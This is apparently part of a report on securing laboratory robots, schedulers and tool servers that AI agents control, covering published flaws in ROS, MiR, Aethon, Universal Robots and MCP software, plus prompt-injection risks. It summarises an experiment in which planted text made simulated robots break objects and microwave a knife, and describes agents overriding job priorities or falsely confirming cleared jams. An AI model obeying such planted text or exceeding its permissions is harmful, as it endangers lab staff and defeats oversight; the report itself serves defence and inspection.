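Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of software tools rather than an operating system. ROS divides a robot's software into small programs called nodes. One node might read the laser scanner while another drives the wheels. Nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics.

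In ROS 1, a master node helps the other nodes find each other and trusts every node that connects. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) explains that the designers deliberately left out security because they had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. This was reasonable for a research tool on a closed network, but scans of the internet found more than 100 publicly accessible computers running a ROS master. They included two robots that could have caused physical harm and that nobody had meant to put online.

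The ROS team stopped providing security updates for ROS 1 after 31 May 2025. Canonical offers continued updates for the last version (*ROS Noetic is EOL*), but these fix flaws in the software without changing its design, which trusts other computers on the network. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) found that nobody was still maintaining the early attempts to add security to ROS 1. A robot that runs ROS 1 therefore needs its own network, with as few other computers on it as possible.

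ROS 2 normally sends its messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial standard that by default lets any program join without proving its identity. But ROS 2 has optional security features, which *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) divides into three parts. Authentication uses certificates to establish who is sending a message. Access control limits what each participant may do, such as which topics it can read or write. Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages or replaying old ones.

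These features are easy to leave off by accident. According to the ROS documentation, security stays off until someone changes a setting, even if all the certificates are in place. Even with security on, a node with faulty certificates will still start, but without security, unless someone changes a second setting to enforce the rules. An inspector should check both settings on the running robot.

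A set of tools called SROS2 creates the certificates and permission files. It can also write the permissions by observing a running robot, which saves a lot of work. But the file will permit whatever the robot was doing at the time, including any unnecessary connections, so somebody should read it before using it.

SROS2 has limits even when it is set up correctly. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes three design flaws that Deng and colleagues found in SROS2 in 2022, which could let a participant keep access without authorisation. Securing each message also takes extra processing, which matters for robots that exchange control messages 100 to 1,000 times a second. Permissions apply to topics, not to the values sent on them, so an agent with a valid certificate and permission to set the speed can set a dangerous speed.

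It is unclear how many laboratories use these features. In a survey that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite, 73% of respondents from the ROS community thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and 26% said they had invested at all.

### Flaws in mobile robots

Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), a Danish company, makes wheeled robots that carry goods. Other manufacturers build on its robots, so a laboratory may own one under another name. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020) lists a flaw that also affects products from Enabled Robotics, which mounts robot arms on mobile bases. In June 2020, the security company Alias Robotics disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in MiR's robots and said it had identified more than 100 flaws. The table shows three of the most serious findings from 2020 and one from 2025.

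| Weakness | What it allowed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Two ROS interfaces that required no login | Taking control of the robot, disabling it or copying its data | A firewall for one interface from version 2.10.2.1, and a login for the other from version 3 |
| Default login for the control panel | Driving the robot through its normal controls | Owners must change the login when they set up the robot |
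| Default password on the safety controller | Disabling the emergency stop | Unique passwords on robots shipped from June 2020; owners of older robots must change theirs |
| Failure to filter requests from logged-in users (2025) | Running any command on the operating system of the robot or fleet server | Version 3.0.0 |

Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-004* (2021) states that the open ROS interfaces did not affect the emergency stop, because a separate safety controller provided it. An intruder could have driven the robot, but the emergency stop should still have worked. The default password on the safety controller removed this protection. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* adds that the robot would still navigate normally after someone had tampered with the safety controller, so staff would be unlikely to notice before an accident. To detect the tampering, they would have to test the stop itself.

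The severity scores do not show this difference. CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software* rates the safety controller flaw at 8.8, below the 9.8 for one of the ROS flaws that left the emergency stop working. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-007* (2021) rates the same safety controller flaw at 9.8.

MiR warns that even after the updates, someone on the customer's own wireless network could reach one of the ROS interfaces, so the robots still need a secured network. The 2025 flaw described in Mobile Industrial Robots' *MSA-16* is the most relevant to a laboratory with an agent, because an attacker needed a login to exploit it and the laboratory may have given the agent one to send the robot on errands.

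The TUG, made by the American company Aethon, is a robot cabinet that delivers medicines and supplies in hospitals. According to Ducklin's *Hospital robot system gets five critical security holes patched*, it can apparently carry up to 600 kg at just under 3 km/h. In 2022, the security company Cynerio found five flaws in the server that controls these robots. SC Magazine reports that a researcher had traced unusual network traffic, which seemed to come from lift and door sensors, to the server.

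Two flaws let someone without a login create administrator accounts or obtain scrambled passwords. A third let that person control the robots, including changing their speed and opening their medicine drawers. The other two could have let an attacker plant malicious code in hospital staff's browsers. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* reports that version 24 of the software fixed the flaws and that Aethon checked every site, updated the system and made sure a firewall was active. At the hospital where Cynerio worked, the server was not visible from the internet, so an attacker would first have needed access to the hospital's network.

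Cynerio found that the security checks ran in the user's browser and the server accepted whatever it received, so anyone who sent commands straight to the server avoided the checks. A laboratory can easily make the same mistake when it connects an agent to an older machine. If the web page refuses to send a robot into a room where people are working but the server does not, an agent that uses the server's programming interface can still send the robot there.

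### Flaws in consumer robots

*From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a review published in April by the security company IOActive, describes 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots: a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a window cleaner. It rates 16 as critical and 14 as high. The findings come from *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Alias Robotics and IOActive that used an AI agent under human supervision to look for flaws.

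Missing logins affected all three robots. The researchers confirmed that a nearby device could send motor commands to the window cleaner without a login. The window cleaner's update function also accepted data without checking for a digital signature, so an attacker might have been able to replace its firmware. The lawnmowers all shared one set of credentials, and the researchers could have combined these with other weaknesses to send commands to 267 machines. The lawnmower also had a mobile phone modem, which bypassed any security on the owner's network. IOActive contacted all three manufacturers but reports no fixes, and the exoskeleton's maker replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

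The paper's evidence supports a smaller gain than IOActive's conclusion that AI compresses months of expert analysis into hours. It reports that AI-led assessments were three to five times faster than expert-led ones, and a separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in only about five hours. Both companies also sell robot security services. But even a threefold speedup reduces the work of searching obscure laboratory robots for flaws, and AI models have improved a lot since the paper appeared in March.

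The review also makes a stronger claim than the paper about physical danger. It states that anyone within 70 metres could use all 177 of the exoskeleton's commands. The researchers had counted these commands by reading the phone app's code, and they described the danger to the wearer as potential. They had not confirmed two of the exoskeleton's 12 flaws with a working attack.

### How far this applies to laboratory arms

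Three consumer products cannot show how common flaws are in laboratory arms, which usually have separate safety controllers and manufacturers that publish security notices. But the same types of flaw occur in industrial arms. Intruder lists a missing login in ABB's OmniCore controller that let someone with access to one network port read and change files. cve.yack.one's *Kuka* lists a 2022 flaw in KUKA's control software in which access control was either unavailable or off by default, so anyone who reached the controller could change the robot's configuration.

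The most important recent case for laboratories is probably a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software on many arms from Universal Robots, which plans to support the Model Hardware Standard. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), published on 11 May, explains that the arm's Dashboard Server, a remote control interface, passed some of the text it received to the operating system without filtering it properly. Someone without a login could therefore run their own commands on the arm's computer. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and version 5.25.1 fixes it. Three days later, CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) reported no known public exploitation.

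An attack works only if the Dashboard Server is on and reachable. As with the bioreactor's screen-sharing, laboratories that automate their arms are the most likely to have it on. Universal Robots suggests that customers who cannot update should turn it off or accept connections only from trusted computers. But the computer that sends the agent's commands would be trusted, so restricting connections offers little protection against a compromised agent. The advisory does not cover whether an intruder could change the arm's safety settings, so laboratories should ask the manufacturer.

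Since the 2020 disclosures, Universal Robots and MiR have joined the CVE programme and now publish their own vulnerability records. More published flaws from these companies may therefore reflect better reporting, and a manufacturer with no published flaws is not necessarily safer.

### Force and speed limits near people

Industrial robots traditionally worked behind fences. IBF Solutions lists three ways for them to work near people: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. In hand-guided control, a person moves the arm directly, so the other two are more relevant to an arm that an agent controls.

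Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot when someone comes too close. The minimum distance has to cover how far both the person and the robot can move before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, a common assumption in safety engineering, while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows evenly to a stop over 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm 0.3 metres, so the minimum distance must be at least 1.1 metres.

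- The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres.
- The arm covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres before it starts to brake.
- The arm covers another 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 metres while braking.

The minimum distance is 1.1 metres, plus a margin for sensor error. If someone doubles the arm's speed but leaves the distance unchanged, the arm may hit a person before it stops. The speed limit and the distance therefore both belong in the safety controller, where the agent cannot change them.

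Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the arm can press or strike. The limits depend on the part of the body, since a hand can withstand contact that would injure an eye. Many arms estimate the force by comparing the effort of their motors with the effort needed to move the arm and its load. A wrong load setting makes this estimate wrong, so an agent that can change the setting could weaken this protection without changing the force limit.

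Neither method makes the object in the gripper safe. A force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, is harmless when spread over one square centimetre of a person's arm. The same force through a needle tip of 0.1 square millimetres produces a thousand times the pressure and will pierce the skin. A robot arm that moves slowly and exerts little force can also pour acid on someone without touching them. Stopping the arm may make things worse if the gripper opens when it loses power, so an inspector should cut the power while the gripper holds a full container of water and see whether it opens.

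### What the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 adds

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application, which includes the object the robot handles and the program it runs. Part 2 contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, such as a box of tissues (ISO, 2025). The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be shown to be safe for work near people. A supplier's claim that an arm is "collaborative" is therefore no evidence that it can safely carry solvent past a technician.

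The standard also covers restarts. IOActive's review describes a woman who died when an industrial robot at a car parts factory in Alabama restarted. An agent that keeps retrying a stopped job could cause a similar accident. After a safety stop, a person who can see the whole area should have to reset the robot before it accepts new commands.

Both parts now include cybersecurity requirements. In Part 1, ISO (2025) limits them "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". This should cover an intruder who could disable an emergency stop, but probably not one who makes the arm swap two harmless samples. Each part has less than a page of design requirements on cybersecurity and also requires a section on it in the manual. WSPS's *New ISO 10218:2025* highlights threat assessments among the new elements. A buyer should ask for this assessment and check that it treats the agent as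 a possible source of harmful commands. The 2011 edition had no such requirements, so an older arm may comply with it even if nobody considered an attack.

Like the instrument standards, ISO 10218 is better suited to a fixed workflow than to an agent. Each new program or container an agent uses could change the application that an engineer assessed. A laboratory could assess a fixed set of containers, contents, speeds and areas, and require a new assessment before the agent uses anything outside that set.

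## Inspecting schedulers, tool servers and remote access

A laboratory can assess a robot arm for a fixed set of containers, speeds and areas, but the arm will still run whatever job the scheduler sends it. The same is usually true of every other machine the scheduler controls. An intruder who takes over a scheduler account may therefore be able to use the whole laboratory, rather than a single device such as a hotplate.

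A single account can give access to many devices, as at the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source software that runs the lab. The software lists 28 devices. Seven are only bookkeeping records, such as a count of clean sample holders, and the other 21 are working equipment, including eight furnaces and two robot arms. One control computer sends commands to all 21. Four of the furnaces receive commands over a serial cable in Modbus, which has no authentication, so anyone who controls that computer can turn on the heat.

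### How a job moves through AlabOS

A person or program submits an experiment to a web server called the dashboard, as structured text listing the samples and tasks. The dashboard checks the format and values, then stores the experiment in a database. One program turns the experiment into an ordered set of tasks, and another starts each task when the earlier ones have finished. A third program assigns devices to tasks, and a fourth passes commands to the devices.

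AlabOS's programs coordinate through a database, which also records where each sample is and which task is using each furnace. The database can run on a local computer or a cloud server. AlabOS checks new experiments at the dashboard, so someone who can write directly to the database may be able to add a job that skips those checks. Inspectors should treat write access to the database as permission to run the equipment.

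People also rely on these records. When the A-Lab has too few furnaces, an operator heats samples elsewhere, using AlabOS to look up where to find them and where to put them afterward. A false position in the records could send the operator to the wrong rack.

Records can become wrong even without an attack. About 4% of the A-Lab's 403 heating tasks hit an error that the software could not recover from, and an operator had to remove the samples and reset the equipment. AlabOS releases a task's devices automatically, whether the task succeeds or fails. This keeps devices from staying reserved, but a furnace that the database lists as free might still be hot, so the next task should check the furnace directly.

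Fei and colleagues write that there is "no distinction between experiments submitted by humans and by AI". This makes it easy to connect an agent, but a laboratory has to add its own way of telling the two apart. Several ordinary functions also need separate permissions. For example, users can give a job a priority from 1 to 100, where 20 is normal. An agent that marks all its jobs as urgent could delay everyone else's without breaking a rule.

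AlabOS also sends operators questions with a list of possible answers, for example when a robot arm fails to pick up a sample, and continues according to the answer they select. An agent that can answer these questions could falsely confirm that someone has cleared a jam.

### Information systems and stored credentials

Many laboratories track samples and results in a laboratory information management system (LIMS). *UniLabOS* (2025), a paper on a laboratory operating system, explains that these systems mostly record what happened and do not command equipment. But if a scheduler takes sample names or work lists from a LIMS, an entry there can change what the equipment does. If someone swaps two sample names, a liquid handler may run the intended test on the wrong tube.

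A scheduler also needs credentials for the systems it uses. An AlabOS project keeps its connection details for the database, notification service and message queue in a configuration file. An agent with command-line access to the same computer may be able to read this file and could use those details to bypass the dashboard. The agent should run under an account that cannot open the file, and the laboratory should know how to replace every credential in it quickly.

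Stolen credentials are a common way to move through larger systems. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) found that, in its cases, every intruder who got past the edge of a cloud system had used valid accounts. The intruders often first got in through services exposed to the internet, and the report lists monitoring dashboards as an example of such services. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence and its cases did not involve laboratories, but the intruders who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 also used legitimate credentials. A laboratory dashboard that can submit and cancel jobs should not be reachable from the open internet.

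### Valid requests with the wrong result

Login checks and correct values do not prevent every failure in this layer. The A-Lab's vial-label printer can safely illustrate some of the remaining problems.

**A trusted program can act on an untrusted request.** Suppose a visiting student is allowed to view the schedule but not to start jobs, while the agent is allowed to do both. The student asks the agent to label a rack of empty vials. The scheduler accepts the job because it comes from the agent's account, so the student has used a permission the student was never given. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and prompt injection is another example.

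The usual remedy is to send the original requester's identity with the job and allow only actions that both the requester and the agent are permitted to take. A tool server that uses one shared administrator login for everyone cannot do this. MCP prohibits a related shortcut, where a tool server accepts an access token issued for a different service. But authorisation is optional in MCP, so an inspector still has to check whether a server uses it.

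**Conditions can change between approval and execution.** Suppose a technician approves a job to label the vials in rack 3, and a colleague swaps the racks an hour later, before the job runs. The machine then labels the wrong vials. Long queues make this more likely, and the A-Lab once received 149 samples in a day.

UniLabOS checks that a device is free just before sending it a job, which leaves less time for the device's status to change. To move material, it checks the route, reserves what it needs, carries out the move, and looks for confirmation from the device and, where available, a sensor. It updates its records only after receiving confirmation. If confirmation fails, it restores the old record and reports an error. This keeps the records accurate but can't reverse physical effects such as a spill.

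A local UniLabOS computer keeps running queued jobs if its connection to the cloud fails. When the developers disconnected a battery assembly station in a test, the scheduler paused the work that depended on it while another station continued. This improves reliability, but a person who approved a job remotely may be unable to withdraw it during an outage. Approvals should therefore expire, and someone on site needs a way to clear the queue.

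The UniLabOS paper goes further than its evidence when it claims that such checks keep physical execution "within the bounds of safety" even when an agent's plan is flawed. Its four demonstrations show that the system can coordinate real equipment, including a workstation that made 5.3 grams of a chemical product, but none tested it against an attacker. The paper also leaves measuring the reliability of agents to future work.

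Two clients can command one device. For example, an agent might tell the scheduler to run a shaker for ten minutes, and a technician might use the manufacturer's application to stop it after two. Each program may show the setting it sent, but the shaker follows whichever command arrived last.

AlabOS prevents conflicts among its own tasks by requiring each task to reserve a device and rejecting commands from any task that has not. But commands from the manufacturer's application and the front panel do not go through AlabOS, so it cannot reject them. If possible, the device should accept network commands only from the scheduler and have a switch that blocks all remote commands while someone works on it by hand.

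New ways to connect agents make this problem more likely. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, reports that Automata is adding the Model Hardware Standard to LINQ, its laboratory automation platform. A laboratory that uses both should test whether an agent can command a device directly while the scheduler has reserved it for another job.

### Limiting what a tool server offers

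The EOS tool server has more than 40 tools. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that these cover system administration as well as devices and data. An agent that mixes colours needs only a few of them. Tools that change something require user approval, but it is safer not to offer an agent the administrative tools at all.

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes InstrMCP, a server that sorts tools into safe, unsafe and dangerous classes and offers an agent only the classes that the chosen setting allows. A separate scanner blocks code with patterns typical of attempts to run arbitrary programs or reach files outside the permitted area. The scanner is a useful second layer, but it can only find patterns that its developers anticipated.

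Dos Reis and Dravid run the agent, the tool server and the link to the microscope on the instrument's own computer. This setup gives a remote intruder less to attack, but a compromised agent can more easily use local flaws like those in MinKNOW.

### Published flaws in MCP software

Security researchers began to publish serious flaws in MCP software within months of its wide adoption. The companies Oligo, JFrog, Cymulate and Cyata reported four of the five cases below, and Asana, which makes project management software, disclosed the fifth.

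| Weakness | What it allowed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No login between two parts of MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers (2025) | Running commands on a developer's computer | Version 0.14.1 added a session token and checks on where requests come from |
| Unfiltered text in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote servers (2025) | A malicious server could run commands on the computer that connected to it | Version 0.1.16 |
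| Weak folder limits in Anthropic's Filesystem server (2025) | Reaching files outside the permitted folder | Version 2025.7.1 |
| Weak separation between customers in Asana's server (2025) | Seeing some data from other organisations | Asana took the server offline and corrected the fault |
| Missing checks on file locations and command options in Anthropic's Git server (disclosed 2026) | Reaching or overwriting files outside the permitted project | Version 2025.12.18; the developers had already removed one unsafe tool |

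None of these programs controls laboratory equipment, but a laboratory may run them beside one that does. A file server that fails to enforce its folder limit could expose the scheduler's configuration file. The mcp-remote flaw shows that connecting to a server can endanger the computer that connects, so an agent should reach only servers on an approved list. Missing logins, unfiltered input and poor separation between users are old weaknesses that ordinary security testing can find. A laboratory that writes its own tool server should have it tested before using it to move anything.

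### Drivers and packages from other people

Few laboratories write all their own software. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, describes a shift from custom scripts to reusable frameworks. A shared framework probably gets more scrutiny than a custom script, but a single malicious update could reach many laboratories.

In September 2025, researchers at Koi Security found that an unofficial MCP server for sending email had begun copying every message to an outsider. More than a dozen earlier versions had been harmless. The publisher deleted the package, but it remained on computers that had already installed it. Reviewing the first version would not have protected a laboratory that then accepted updates automatically.

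The same month, a self-spreading program infected more than 500 packages in npm, the main public library of JavaScript software, according to CISA. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. CISA advised organisations to return to versions from before the attack and replace their credentials. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that many programs use to call AI models. Both also stole credentials, and the Python package library removed them within hours.

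A malicious package is especially dangerous on a scheduler because the scheduler stores credentials for many other systems. A laboratory can reduce the risk by recording the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package, installing packages from its own reviewed copies, and waiting some days before accepting routine updates. Waiting would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, with a person deciding whether to install them.

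Drivers need a further check because a fault in one can make equipment move. UniLabOS reads a new driver's source code before running it, confirms that its functions have the expected names and inputs, and then adds the driver without restarting. This check catches a malformed driver, but not one that sends a heater the value 600 when asked for 60 °C or one that secretly does something extra. AlabOS requires a restart before a changed task takes effect, which is less convenient but gives the laboratory an obvious time to require a review.

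Simulation can miss a bad driver. In AlabOS's simulation mode, developers usually make the functions that communicate with the equipment return preset values, so the translation code in those functions never runs. Someone therefore has to test a new driver on the real device, with water or an empty container, and compare the result with a reading from an independent instrument.

### Customer portals and cloud laboratories

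Customers of a cloud laboratory can command its equipment through their portal accounts, though staff or software may check their requests first. An intruder could use a legitimate customer's account, so verifying customers only when they open accounts is not enough.

An unusual command language offers little protection. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes a language-model agent that learned a university cloud laboratory's scripting language from its documentation and then carried out chemical reactions from start to finish. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a protocol between agents and instruments, notes that outside agents cannot find or command individual instruments at Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial facility. The paper presents this as a limitation, but it also helps security, because the operator can check every request in one place.

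RAND, an American research organisation, published the most detailed public survey of cloud laboratories in 2025. Smith and colleagues report that it covers 15 organisations in five countries and lists each one's scientific field, size and number of instruments where these are public. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes much larger estimates. The count depends partly on whether it includes the many automated laboratories that do not accept outside customers.

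The cloud laboratory industry is small, which makes it easier to organise. In a 2024 commentary, RAND researchers proposed a Cloud Laboratory Security Consortium, modelled on the group in which gene synthesis companies agree on how to screen orders. Its members would share screening methods, follow common standards for verifying customers and exchange data, so that a customer rejected by one laboratory could not simply go to another. Smith and colleagues add that many gene synthesis companies have adopted voluntary screening without harming their growth.

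The proposal cannot rely on screening procedures alone, because experts told Smith and colleagues that many steps in a harmful biological procedure look like routine work. The operators Smith and colleagues interviewed did not sequence the genetic material in customers' samples. The researchers also doubt that voluntary cooperation alone could sustain the data sharing needed to detect an attacker who divides work among laboratories, and suggest involving national authorities.

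SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that cloud laboratories make export controls harder for governments to apply. These controls developed largely around the transfer of goods and technology, but a remote customer can use equipment that never leaves the building. A consortium also wouldn't stop an intruder who bypasses the portal and takes over the scheduler, but it would complement the security tiers that Smith and colleagues propose, which include protection against such intrusions.

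Identity becomes harder to manage when several institutions connect their equipment. *LAP* describes a campaign that linked laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka, and made and tested more than 1,000 candidate laser materials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes InternLab, a platform that lets agents combine equipment across institutions. InternLab checks authorisation before an action reaches the physical system and returns a record afterwards. The UniLabOS paper lists identity management across institutions, and separation between their users, as work still to do. A laboratory that joins such a network should keep its own power to reject any outside job.

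### What an inspector should ask to see

The laboratory should list every client, meaning every person, program or service that can send a request to the scheduler, its database or a device. The list should include agents, scripts, the LIMS, staff who maintain drivers, and manufacturers with remote access. Comparing it with the accounts and network connections in use will often reveal clients missing from the list, such as a script that a former student left running.

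Each client also needs a record of what it may do. The permissions below are an illustration for a small chemistry laboratory.

| Client | Submit jobs | Cancel jobs | Answer operator questions | Install drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Approved task types, normal priority | Its own | No | No |
| Technician | Yes | Any | Yes | No |
| LIMS | No, supplies sample names only | No | No | No |
| Driver maintainer | Test jobs only | Its own | No | Yes, after a colleague's review |
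| Manufacturer's remote service | No | No | No | One instrument, during a booked visit |

The scheduler has to enforce these permissions, because instructing the agent to respect them does not prevent it from exceeding them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues argue in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) that a laboratory becomes autonomous only when its agent can be trusted to act unsupervised and knows when to defer to a person. They demonstrated an agent with bounded authority on a chemical analysis instrument. An agent's judgement about when to defer is valuable, but a compromised agent may lose it. The inspector can test whether the scheduler enforces the permissions by using the agent's account to request a harmless action that the agent is not allowed to take, such as cancelling a job in which a technician labels an empty vial.

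To verify that commands are traceable, the inspector should choose a physical action from the past week, such as a furnace door opening, and ask staff to trace it to its cause. The device's record should lead to a scheduler task, the task to a submission, and the submission to an account. If the account belongs to an agent, staff should also be able to identify the person who made the request and the text the agent had read. The server, not the client, should attach the account name to each job, because any client can put a false name in the job's description.

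The records also need protection from the programs they describe. AlabOS logs its activity in a central database and can copy finished experiments to a separate one, which its operators leave unchanged. This guards against accidental loss, but an intruder could alter a record before it is copied. Smith and colleagues propose using hardware to prevent logs from being overwritten, even by someone who controls the laboratory's software. Until such logs are common, a laboratory can send each entry immediately to another computer where the scheduler's account can add records but not edit or delete them.

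## How the agent itself can issue harmful commands

An agent with the right permissions may still send a harmful command because it is mistaken, compromised or misaligned, and each of these causes leaves different traces. Permissions can limit which commands the agent's account may send, and a protected log can show that the account sent a command, but neither explains why the agent sent it.

### Mistakes about what is happening on the bench

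Claude mistook the effects of foaming samples for software bugs while Genentech was testing the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). The test used the BCA assay, a standard way to measure how much protein a sample contains, which needs a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader to work together. According to Anthropic, only a physical correction could fix the errors.

Some faults, such as foam, leave few traces in software. A pipette that draws up bubbles delivers less liquid than the program specified, and bubbles in the plate can disturb the plate reader's light measurement. Even when the code is correct, an agent looking for a bug might restart the driver, rewrite the script and run the step again, which uses up more sample and may create more foam.

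Companies want agents to do this kind of work. Automata plans to use MHS to handle instrument errors, and QIAGEN, which makes equipment for purifying DNA and RNA, is experimenting with it for troubleshooting. In another, successful pilot at the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that returns a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. If the laser lost its frequency ten times a day, a person would have to step in about once every two weeks. That failure rate is acceptable for a laser that merely stops working, but not for a reaction that overheats when recovery fails.

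In a self-driving laboratory, a misread result can also lead to further wrong commands. If the agent misreads foam as a low protein concentration, it may spend the next round correcting a problem that does not exist.

### How well models judge laboratory evidence

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of judgement with 756 questions from organic chemistry and materials science. Each question combines evidence from a real laboratory, such as a photograph, instrument screen or chromatogram, with a description of the experiment so far. The model has to work out what state the experiment is in, what caused it or what to do next, and answer in its own words. Twenty-two people with laboratory experience wrote the questions, and two other experts checked each one.

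Each answer received 0 to 3 points under a scoring guide specific to its question. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 45.8% of the available points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 41.9%. The weakest of the eight models scored 28.8%.

These scores are less alarming when compared with human scores. On a subset of 100 chemistry questions, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five PhD participants averaged 45.9%, which is 2.2 percentage points above Claude Opus 4.7. The questions are evidently hard, and ten people are too few for a precise comparison. But a PhD chemist at a real bench can look again, touch the flask or ask a colleague. The models had no tools either, so an agent that can take another measurement might also do better than its score suggests.

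The models did worst on the steps after a reaction, such as separating and purifying the product, where they averaged 34.9%. The right action at this stage often depends on what happened earlier. Two clear liquids can look identical in a photograph even though one contains the product and the other is waste. An agent that has lost track of the earlier steps could discard the wrong one.

Li and colleagues also gave the models images that did not match the question. The average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, which shows that the models were using the images. They still earned about half of their usual points with the wrong images, presumably by giving answers that were plausible for that type of experiment. An agent with a misaligned camera could likewise give a convincing description of a flask it cannot see.

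In most of the errors that experts found in the three best models' answers, the model either misread the evidence or gave an explanation or proposed an action that conflicted with it. The second kind of error is easier to catch because a reviewer can compare the agent's description with its command. For example, if the agent writes that the flask is still boiling and then commands the arm to open it, a reviewer doesn't need to be a chemist to see the contradiction.

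GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers, including their own, without knowing which model had written each one. Two experts regraded about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, and their averages differed from the automated ones by less than 1.4 percentage points in every category. This supports the grading of Claude's answers, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini may still have favoured answers in their own style. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are better evidence of which tasks are difficult than of how often a current agent will fail.

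An agent may know safety rules but fail to apply them. *LabShield* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models and found that scores on multiple-choice safety questions poorly predicted how safely a model acted in laboratory tasks. A model may select "never heat a sealed vessel" from four options and still fail to notice that the vessel in front of the robot is capped. A high score on a written safety test is therefore weak evidence that a supplier's agent can run a laboratory bench safely.

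*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls the difference between a correctly formed command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". It warns that a plausible procedure can, for example, specify the wrong reaction conditions, put steps in a dangerous order or rely on outdated safety knowledge. It also argues that laboratories need safeguards outside the model, citing models' failures on LabSafety Bench, a test of identifying laboratory hazards and predicting their consequences. Better scores would not change this conclusion much, because even an agent as good as a PhD chemist would sometimes be wrong, and laboratories do not rely on chemists' judgement alone to stop a heater from starting a fire.

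When an agent makes an honest mistake, its notes usually show the misreading and its commands follow from it. Similar evidence also tends to produce similar errors. At Genentech, a supervisor could have looked for repeated attempts at one step where the code changed between attempts but the sample did not. This pattern is a good reason to send someone to the bench.

### Instructions in the material an agent reads

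Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as text in the same input. Each time it reads something like a bottle label, the model has to infer that the text is not an instruction to follow, which a person would already know. The table lists examples of text a laboratory agent might read, though the entries will differ for each laboratory.

| Text | Who might be able to write it | When the agent would read it |
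|---|---|---|
| Sample names and labels | Customers, visitors and anyone who registers samples | While identifying or loading samples |
| Instrument error messages | Anyone who can change the instrument's software or the file names it repeats | After a failure |
| Run logs | Every program that adds entries, including other agents | While working out what happened |
| Articles, manuals and online procedures | Their authors and whoever runs the website | While planning |
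| Notes and screens within view of a camera | Anyone who can enter the room | During a run |

Error messages need particular care because an agent reads them for advice on what to do next. A legitimate message may include instructions to restart a pump or change a setting, so a planted instruction does not look unusual.

An attacker can also corrupt the source well before the agent reads it. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) describes attacks on the references and databases from which a model retrieves information. The corrupted material need not contain an instruction. A false boiling point in a trusted database could lead an agent to choose a dangerous temperature while following its user's wishes exactly.

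### An experiment with several robots

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) measured what planted text could make simulated robots do. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini planned the robots' actions for harmless tasks in a virtual kitchen, such as putting food in the fridge. The researchers put hostile text either in the task instructions or in the description of what a robot could see, as if the robot had read it on a sign. The two harmful goals were to break two objects and to put a knife in a microwave, which took four steps in the right order.

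In 54 of 80 single-robot runs, the robot carried out at least some of the harmful actions. It resisted and finished its task in only six. In the other 20, the attacker's text kept the robot from finishing its task but didn't make it carry out any harmful actions.

In ten of the 54 runs, the robot also finished its assigned task. A supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have recorded these runs as successes. Similarly, a laboratory agent could deliver the requested measurement and also change a setting on another instrument.

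The software between the model and the simulated robot blocked almost nothing, so the robot carried out nearly every harmful action the model attempted. The only one that failed did so because the robot could not perform it at that moment, for example because it was not holding the object.

Longer sequences of actions were harder to induce. When the hostile text appeared in what the robots saw, they completed an average of 63% of the actions in the two-step goal but only 15% in the four-step goal. This difference gives a laboratory limited protection, because leaving a hotplate on requires no action and many of the other commands in a hazard table require only one.

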